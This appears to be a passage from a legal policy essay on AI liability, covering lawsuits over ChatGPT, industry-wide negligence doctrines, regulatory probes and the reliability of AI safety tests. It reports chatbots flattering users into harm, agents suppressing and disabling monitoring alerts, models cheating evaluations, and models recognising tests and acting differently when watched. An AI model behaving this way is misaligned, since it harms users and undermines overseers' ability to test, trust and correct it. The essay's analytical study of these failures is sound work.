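Judges in social media cases have drawn a similar line between design and content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes an order of 9 June in which a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content on the platform. Meta expects to win on appeal.

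Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than on a social media platform. Endless scrolling works the same whatever people post, whereas a chatbot's flattery exists only in the words it produces. A plaintiff would have to treat the training that made the chatbot flattering as the design, and the flattery as its result. This seems the right approach, since the developer chose the training but did not write the replies.

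The largest group of claims is in San Francisco, where Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court ordered on 30 January 2026 that a set of suits against OpenAI be handled jointly. They are now called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The cases can now share evidence and legal arguments, which should reduce the repeated work that supporters of common standards complain about, though only for one developer's models.

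Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination concern deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of them, the families also claim that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's law against aiding suicide. A court could accept that claim without deciding whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

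In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT is a "software based service", which would take it outside strict product liability if the court agrees. *From murders to suicides* in the Hindustan Times reports that in the Raine case OpenAI blamed the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT. That defence is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, because manufacturers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse. California bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, but OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have designed a safer chatbot.

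The cases have moved slowly. In August, Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Four more suits filed in October may join these cases. No report of a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, or a defective one, had appeared by late November.

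A separate federal case concerns one of the same events. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a judge found a state court suit by his mother's estate was not reason enough to dismiss his own estate's claim. The judge thought that whether ChatGPT caused her death and whether it caused his suicide were not necessarily the same question. Victims of a single model may therefore still need separate evidence of its effect on each of them.

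OpenAI has also argued in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported on 21 October that OpenAI had made these arguments in asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked for dismissal in late November, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). A decision on that motion could give the first clear answer on whether ChatGPT is a product.

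Florida's own case, filed on 1 June, bears more directly on the distinction between design and technology. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the complaint has ten counts, including strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. It objects that ChatGPT's memory was on by default, that the free version does not check users' ages, and that parental controls work only if the child's account is linked voluntarily.

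These look like ordinary design choices, since OpenAI could turn memory off by default or add an age check without retraining the model. Florida can therefore easily name a reasonable alternative, even though its courts do not require one. OpenAI can reply that turning memory off would make the chatbot less useful and that age checks intrude on adults' privacy, and jurors often weigh such drawbacks.

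Florida's complaint about accuracy is a weaker design claim. The state cites an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. This is good evidence that an advertisement promising reliability was misleading. But an industry-wide figure suggests that ChatGPT's errors may be a property of the technology. To show otherwise, the state would need to compare ChatGPT's own error rate with the lowest rate achieved by any chatbot.

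Florida's lawyers also gave OpenAI some help in their September request for a temporary injunction, quoted by WLRN, by writing that the defendants "provide a service without fully knowing how it works". OpenAI wants the courts to call ChatGPT a service. The rest of the quotation supports Florida's argument that the company took a risk it did not understand, but it could also describe every developer of large AI models.

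The case is back in state court, and the request for an injunction was still undecided in late October. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. They add that, counting Florida's case, many of the same claims are now before nine state courts.

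Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Focusing on what OpenAI told the public is sensible, because a state can prove that an assurance was false without proving that a safer model was possible. However, winning on that ground might lead only to more honest advertising. The nine courts could also reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, since each will apply its own state's law.

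### When the model is inside somebody else's product

In most of these cases OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot, so the courts have not had to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. The law on components is the nearest guide. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), the supplier of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and the combination was defective. A company that sells a sound electric motor is not liable when a customer builds it into a lawnmower without a blade guard.

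Like the motor's maker, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot follow what every customer does with it. But the motor's maker can print the maximum load on the casing, whereas the developer cannot list everything its model might do wrong. The customer cannot open the model to inspect it either. Many developers also run the model on their own servers and can change it after the customer has built a product around it, so they keep far more control than the motor's maker does.

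Garcia's case touched on the problem because she also sued Google, alleging that its models were part of the app. Judge Conway let the component-supplier claim against Google proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating the models. The settlement also covered Google, so the court did not answer this question either.

Suppose a clinic builds a chatbot for its patients on a developer's model. With the developer's standard settings, the model wrongly agrees in 3% of conversations that a patient can stop taking their medicine. The clinic instructs it to be warm and never to contradict a patient, and the rate rises to 12%. About three-quarters of the failures come from the clinic's instruction and a quarter from the model. If the clinic keeps the standard settings instead, most of the responsibility should fall on the developer, provided that a safer design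 was available.

The clinic's share of the blame should be larger if the developer had clearly warned customers not to use the model for medical advice, and smaller if the developer had advertised it to clinics. The developer is also partly to blame for the extra failures, because it could easily foresee that customers would ask for a friendly chatbot. A model that stops giving sound medical advice whenever it is told to be warm arguably has a defect of its own.

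The EU's Directive would let a patient claim from either company. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, unless the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's maker. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost between them.

Making the developer liable for the full amount protects patients if the clinic goes bankrupt. It may also lead the developer to check what its customers are building, or to stop selling to small ones. A fairer starting point would be to make the developer liable for failures that appear under its standard settings, and the deployer liable for those its own changes introduce. The developer would publish its failure rates under those settings, and the deployer would repeat the test on the finished product,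 so that a court could see how many failures each had caused.

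## Whether one company can be held responsible for what its competitors also do

OpenAI told California that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. Companies in other industries have argued in court for about a century that their competitors did the same thing. American judges usually admit this as evidence, but they rarely accept it as a complete defence.

### Tugs without radios

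In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale then caught them off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the storm warnings broadcast along the coast. The trial court's opinion, *The T.J. Hooper* (S.D.N.Y. 1931), records the owner's reply that the weather had looked fine until the tugs were far beyond the breakwater. Four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm, according to the study guide Casebriefs.

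The tugs' owner lost again on appeal, in Hand (1932), *The Tj Hooper*. Writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do. But he wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts decide what care the law requires because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

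The T.J. Hooper is a slightly weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Judge Learned Hand found no settled custom, since some tugs carried radios and others did not, so he could have decided the case without saying that some precautions are required even if everyone disregards them. Later courts have nevertheless quoted that line so often that it is now a standard part of negligence law.

The barges were also at fault, because they leaked and their pumps failed. Each tug still had to pay half the loss of its barge, and tug and barge were jointly liable to the owners of the coal.

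In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug crews could have taken shelter from a gale if they had received weather warnings by radio. A plaintiff relying on the case against an AI developer would likewise ask about precautions that were already available, such as a properly sealed test environment and staff who watched the agents. If rivals also neglected these precautions, the whole industry may have been careless.

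### What custom still proves

A common practice can show a jury what is practicable, what it costs and what people in the trade know. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, Vincent Trimarco was badly cut when the glass door of his bathtub broke in a rented flat. The door was ordinary glass, although shatterproof glass was becoming the norm. New York's highest court held that a jury could treat a landlord's departure from common practice as evidence of negligence, and compliance with it as evidence of care, but still had to decide whether the practice itself was reasonable. The court ordered a new trial because the first jury had heard some evidence it should not have.

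OpenAI could therefore cite METR's statement to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. This would be useful evidence, but a custom among a handful of companies probably deserves less weight than one among hundreds of landlords. Five developers can all skip the same precaution because each sees the other four skipping it. A jury might also hear that OpenAI's own researchers had considered the missing monitoring important.

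### When nobody knows who made the product

Some plaintiffs have gone further and sued a whole industry. *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (Weinstein, 1972) concerned blasting caps, the small charges that set off dynamite. Caps without a warning label had injured thirteen children in ten states between 1955 and 1959, and the families apparently could not tell which company had made which cap. They sued six manufacturers, almost the entire American industry, along with their trade association.

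The families alleged that the companies had collected accident figures through the association, jointly considered and rejected putting warnings on the caps, and lobbied against laws that would have required them. The figures showed 86 to 137 accidents a year. Judge Jack Weinstein ruled that the companies could be jointly liable if they had jointly controlled the risk.

The families could prove joint control by showing an explicit agreement, or parallel behaviour that implied a tacit one. They might also succeed against companies that had acted independently but followed the same industry practice. Because the families could not identify the maker, each company might then have to prove that it had not made the cap. Weinstein indicated that common practice alone would not be enough in the companion case, where the plaintiffs said they knew the makers.

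Hall would apply to AI developers if they had agreed to leave out a precaution. They meet to discuss safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and now under the White House accord, but no public evidence shows such an agreement. Several companies' safety frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weak, and a plaintiff might call this a tacit agreement. That argument seems unconvincing, because a company can watch a competitor without cooperating with it.

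Weinstein also cited a nineteenth-century case in which two men raced horses down a crowded street and one of them hit somebody. The other man was liable too, because the race had created the danger. The two riders had chosen to race each other, whereas AI companies, though critics often say they are in a race, can compete for customers without agreeing on anything.

The California Supreme Court took a different approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court thought the approach in *Hall* was unsuitable for so many companies, particularly because the government had influenced how they tested and labelled the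 drug.

The California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that Sindell could sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. A company that had sold 10% of the drug would pay $100,000 of a $1m award. Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. Courts in many other states have refused to adopt the rule, and those that have adopted it rarely apply it beyond DES.

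Developers of chatbots are usually much easier to identify, because the user has an account and the company keeps a log of the conversation. The family of a teenager who used ChatGPT knows whom to sue. Market-share liability would make Google and Anthropic pay for a conversation they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI pay less than it should.

Logs help only if the company that holds them checks them and reports truthfully what they show. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the July attack, Hugging Face might still be looking for the attacker.

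Models that people download and run on their own machines are the most likely exception. Suppose somebody uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the hospital loses $10m, and investigators can narrow the model down to one of three. The DES pills were nearly identical, so market share was a fair measure of the harm each company did. AI models differ, so dividing the loss by market share could make a careful developer pay too much. The table assumes that a common test has measured how often each model agrees to help with such an attack.

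| Model | Share of downloads | Agrees to help | Payment by market share | Payment by share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 2% | $5.0m | $1.6m |
| Q | 30% | 4% | $3.0m | $1.9m |
| R | 20% | 20% | $2.0m | $6.5m |

Model R accounts for most of the danger, but its developer would pay the least under the market-share rule in *Sindell*. Weighting each developer's market share by its model's test result corrects this and gives every developer a reason to improve that result. A court would need reliable test results and download figures, and the download figures would not include copies that users pass to one another.

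Public nuisance law can also hold several companies responsible without proof of whose product harmed which victim. Ten Californian cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint, alleging that they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies, though nobody had traced the paint in any particular house to its maker. The trial judge had examined what each company did and cleared two other manufacturers because the evidence against them was too weak.

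### Social media on trial

A jury can also divide blame among competitors when it knows who they are. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first personal injury case to go to trial over social media addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said the apps had hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, distorted body image and suicidal thoughts. She sued Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok, but Snap and TikTok settled before trial.

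Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury found that both companies were negligent in designing their platforms and failed to warn of dangers they knew about. It awarded $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the total, or $4.2m.

KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first in which a jury found that social media apps should be treated as defective products. This is a slight overstatement, because the findings Duffy reports were negligence and failure to warn. A company can be negligent in designing something that the law does not class as a product, so the verdict helps plaintiffs seeking strict liability for chatbots less than it seems to.

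Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This is close to the defence that every company has the problem, and the jury dealt with it by dividing the damages among the defendants. The same method would suit a case in which a user took harmful advice from three chatbots, but not the attack on Hugging Face, because no competitor's agents took part.

The verdict, which the trial judge upheld in June, does not bind other juries, but it can change what companies expect to pay. In May all four companies agreed to pay a combined $27m to a school district in Kentucky, according to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026). The other three had already settled the next Los Angeles case when Snap did so on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

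One reason to settle is to keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). So one company's defeat may change an industry quickly without establishing which designs are acceptable.

### Warning every developer at once

Public authorities can approach all the competitors together. In August 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and small makers of companion apps.

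In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the attorneys general cited at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides. They asked the companies to test models for these faults before release, allow independent audits and prepare recall procedures. Recalling a chatbot is easier than recalling a car because the developer can restore an earlier version on its own servers.

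These demands come close to a common testing standard, but they lack a shared test and a pass mark. Thirteen companies could each run a different test and report that they had complied. A letter also has no legal force by itself. Its main value may come later in court, where a company that received it can hardly claim it was never warned about flattery.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has more power to make companies answer. A senior official called its investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories industry-wide, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (30 September 2026). The commission opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack,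 according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The commission expects to demand documents and testimony from executives, and to examine METR.

An inquiry could ask every company the same questions and compare their failure rates. If, for example, OpenAI had 80 losses of control in 4 million test runs and a rival had 10 in 100,000, the rival would have fewer incidents but five times the rate, at 10 per 100,000 runs compared with OpenAI's 2. California's suit cannot easily produce that comparison because it has only one defendant.

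But an inquiry may not lead to any penalty. The FTC has not said whether it has found violations or what enforcement might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its 2024 inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers ended in a staff report.

### Eight states against one developer

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October took the opposite approach. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*.

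Besides the charge that OpenAI misled the public about safety, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. Much of the case concerns design. According to *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that this leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) likewise describes the suits as using consumer law to challenge design.

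The claims rest partly on what OpenAI promised, so it matters less whether rival chatbots also flatter people. If OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for children while knowing it was not, the fact that a rival had a similar chatbot would not be a defence.

The states want penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT works and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. The states also ask the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That demand is much harder to justify against one company, since several laboratories are working on self-improvement.

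OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for young users and would work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. Six of the eight states, all except Kansas and Montana, had already signed the August 2025 letter to the industry, as had California and Florida.

### Is it fair to sue one company first?

Suing one company before its competitors is usually lawful. A speeding driver cannot escape a fine by pointing out that other cars were going just as fast. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a maker of car parts asked the Supreme Court to suspend a Federal Trade Commission order against illegal pricing until its competitors faced the same order. The court left that decision to the commission. In a similar case in 1967, the court added that the commission could not arbitrarily destroy one of many offenders in an industry. These rulings concern a federal agency, but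 state attorneys general generally have similar freedom to choose their cases. To get a suit dismissed because its competitors were not sued, OpenAI would probably need evidence of an improper motive, such as punishment for its political views.

The practical objection is stronger, because users may leave for a competitor that fails more often. Suppose a chatbot has 100m users, each has one conversation, and 4 in every 10,000 conversations end in harmful flattery. That is 40,000 failures. A court orders the developer to halve its rate, and the chatbot becomes less pleasant to use. If 30m users move to a rival that fails in 10 of every 10,000 conversations, the total rises to 44,000. If only 20m move, it falls to 36,000. The order reduces the total only if fewer than 25m leave, and nobody can be sure beforehand how many will.

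Suing one company first may give its rivals more reason not to look for failures or report them. A court could ease this problem by reducing penalties for companies that disclose failures promptly.

Bonta's main reply is that the case concerns OpenAI's own decisions. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also quotes him saying that innovation must follow the law "no matter the product or the company". Evidence of how OpenAI's managers treated warnings would support him even if every rival's models misbehaved at the same rate.

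Some of the state's other evidence is less clearly about OpenAI alone. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites two disclosures the company made this autumn. In one, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which supports the claim that its own controls were weak. In the other, it reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That sounds like a property of the technology, though it also gave OpenAI a reason to supervise its strongest models more closely.

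OpenAI's leaders have argued more broadly that safety is a shared responsibility. Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to cars, which became safer partly through better roads and the enforcement of seat belt and traffic laws. The comparison is fair, but better roads did not excuse manufacturers from fixing faulty brakes, and a customer injured by them can sue the manufacturer without first suing every other carmaker.

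Whether it is fair to hold one company responsible for a failure its competitors share depends largely on what the court orders. OpenAI can correct misleading advertising, check its users' ages and monitor its own agents without waiting for anyone else. If a court ordered it to stop building a kind of model that its rivals are also building, it would lose customers, and nobody might be any safer.

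A settlement with one company can also bring in its rivals. In August 2026 Meta agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers and to pay a total of up to $18bn to nearly every state and territory. According to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), $5bn of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. This gives the states a large financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. A settlement with OpenAI could likewise make part of the payment depend on Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI agreeing to similar terms.

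## Whether a common test can measure these failures well enough

If several developers accepted the same terms, in a settlement or under a law, someone would have to test whether their models met them. Before relying on the test, a regulator or judge would want evidence that it measures the behaviour it names (construct validity), gives much the same result when repeated (reliability) and predicts what the model does in ordinary use (predictive validity). A flattery test made only of trivia questions could be reliable without measuring flattery or predicting whether the model flatters people in ordinary use.

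American judges already ask similar questions about scientific evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a federal judge considers, among other things, whether anyone has tested an expert's method and how often it is wrong. Florida's courts take the same approach, while California's ask mainly whether scientists in the field generally accept a new technique. A developer that failed an evaluation with no known error rate would have obvious grounds to challenge the result.

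In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Definitions of flattery would probably be contested too.

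The review is a fair warning, but it provides little evidence about the newest safety tests. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two of them independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another check is whether scores on one flattery test correlate with scores on other flattery tests, but not with scores on tests of something unrelated, such as general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 benchmarks. A regulator could reasonably require this check before setting a pass mark.

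### Failures too rare to see

Suppose an agent exceeds its authorised limits once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that it stays within those limits for 500 runs in a row is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so most tests of 500 runs would not detect the failure.

A test of 500 runs with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.6%, because a model with that rate would still pass all 500 runs about 5% of the time, the usual cut-off in statistics. That rate would mean about 6,000 failures in a million uses. The highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, provided none fail. The table uses a cost of $5 per run, although a long agent task could cost far more.

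| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures at that rate in a million uses | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | $2,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $150,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $15m |

Repeated attempts make a small test even weaker. If the standard required 500 runs without a failure and let the developer try three times, an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would have a 94% chance of passing at least once. A standard should therefore count every attempt.

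The best achieved rate is also misleading for rare failures. Suppose five developers' agents all have a true failure rate of one in 1,000 runs, and a tester runs each 500 times. There is a 99% chance that at least one agent will not fail in the test. The agents that did fail could then appear worse designed, although all five are equally safe.

Frequent failures are much easier to compare across models than rare ones. If one chatbot wrongly agrees with patients in 3% of conversations and another in 18%, about 60 conversations with each would usually be enough to show the difference. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% with the same confidence would take about 23,500 runs of each model. A family suing over a chatbot's flattery may therefore find good evidence that a rival chatbot was safer, but an official who has to certify that an agent will almost never break into a server can't get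 comparable evidence from ordinary test runs.

Testers can observe more failures by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. AISI's researchers suspect that nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. Suppose agents break the rules in 20% of such tasks and hardly ever in others, and that one real task in 200 is nearly impossible. The overall rate is then about one in 1,000, but 500 runs on nearly impossible tasks would produce about 100 failures, enough to study. The predicted overall rate depends on the estimate of one in 200, which has to come from records of ordinary use and may be wrong. If the true figure were one in 50, users would encounter four times as many failures as the test predicted.

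### When the test itself is faulty

OpenAI has given up on two leading programming benchmarks this year, even though programming ought to be easier to test than flattery, because a program usually either works or doesn't. Both benchmarks take their tasks from real software projects and use automatic checks to test whether the model's solution works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's audit found models had seen some of the problems in training. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems audited also had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the proportion in the whole benchmark was probably lower.

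OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The leading models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's later audit of that benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some checks required details that were missing from the instructions, and others were so weak that incomplete work passed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so they may have missed faults in the other 445.

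A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, only about 512 were sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Weak checks could account for some of these passes and copying for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

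A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Its results are probably closer to OpenAI's than they seem, because OpenAI also counted tasks with weak checks, which are broken but still solvable. The engineers in OpenAI's audit thought weak checks were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two estimates fall to about 25% and 23%.

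SWE-Bench Pro was repeatable enough for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, to reproduce the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Two organizations can therefore agree on a score even when many of the tasks behind it are faulty.

A few faulty items could matter even more in a test with a strict pass mark. Suppose a chatbot gives in to mistaken users in 3% of sound conversations, and the limit is 5%. If one conversation in 20 is so badly written that the grader always records a failure, the chatbot's measured rate would be 7.9% and it would fail. A standard would need independent checks of every item and a right of appeal.

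### Models that cheat or recognise the test

A model's behaviour can also make the measurement unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

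METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was this wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

A common standard could make everyone use the same scoring rule, which would at least make the results comparable. But the right rule depends on the purpose of the test. An official who wants to know what a model could do in the wrong hands might count some of the cheating as skill, while a judge considering whether the model obeys limits would count it as a failure.

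METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on long-term trends and partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but also that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A test with legal consequences would need a tester free to publish unwelcome results.

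METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. Suppose a model breaks rules in 5% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, its measured rate will be 2.6%, and it will meet a 3% limit even though its rate in ordinary use is 5%.

An agent that recognises a test might also do worse on it, agreeing to a request it would refuse in real use because it thinks nobody can be hurt. In a joint exercise by government institutes, an agent agreed to create a false identity for an official application while describing the task as an exercise and advising responsible use. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, counted at least two such cases for one model and five for another among the 156 English tasks each model was given.

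METR warns that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had found incidents through internal monitoring and shared them. It thinks the usual pre-release tests cannot show whether a model is hiding its faults, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A falling failure rate is still usually good news, but a regulator should ask how the developer achieved it.

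### What government testers found together

Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024 and includes the British and American institutes. Members have run three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test.

In the third, Singapore's institute gave two unnamed models tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, and people from the participating institutes judged the results. Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. Model A did better in every language, but its pass rate varied from 33% to 57%. With one run of 156 tasks per language, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 points between the best and worst languages. Translation errors, differences between the judges or real differences in the model's behaviour probably explain the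 rest of the gap.

The pass rate also mixed harm with incompetence. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. A regulator therefore could not read Model B's 23% purely as a measure of danger.

Seah and colleagues also compared human judges with two AI models acting as judges. The better AI judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28%, and says the AI judges were usually too lenient. If all of the better judge's disagreements had favoured Model A, Model A's pass rate would have risen from 46% to about 69%.

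People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A standard can settle such cases in advance, which would probably improve agreement more than a better AI judge would. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which covers an earlier joint safety test in several languages, recommends trying out AI judges with different models, wording and languages before trusting them.

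The third exercise also tested two other models on hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 39 tasks (49%) in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45 (57%). A single attempt would have been a poor guide to about half of the benchmark. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but barely fell after that.

Changing the wording of the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference to the success rate. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Drafters of a standard should therefore probably spend more time choosing tasks than perfecting the instructions.

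Even the published accounts need checking. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse when the testers raised the setting that makes answers more varied, while Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary switches the two models. Somebody probably swapped the labels. That mistake is harmless in a study of methods but would be serious in evidence against a named company.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should state their purpose, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report uncertainty. They had not settled how to test a finished product rather than the model inside it, which matters a good deal for chatbots. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, called the consensus preliminary and said that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the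 discussions.

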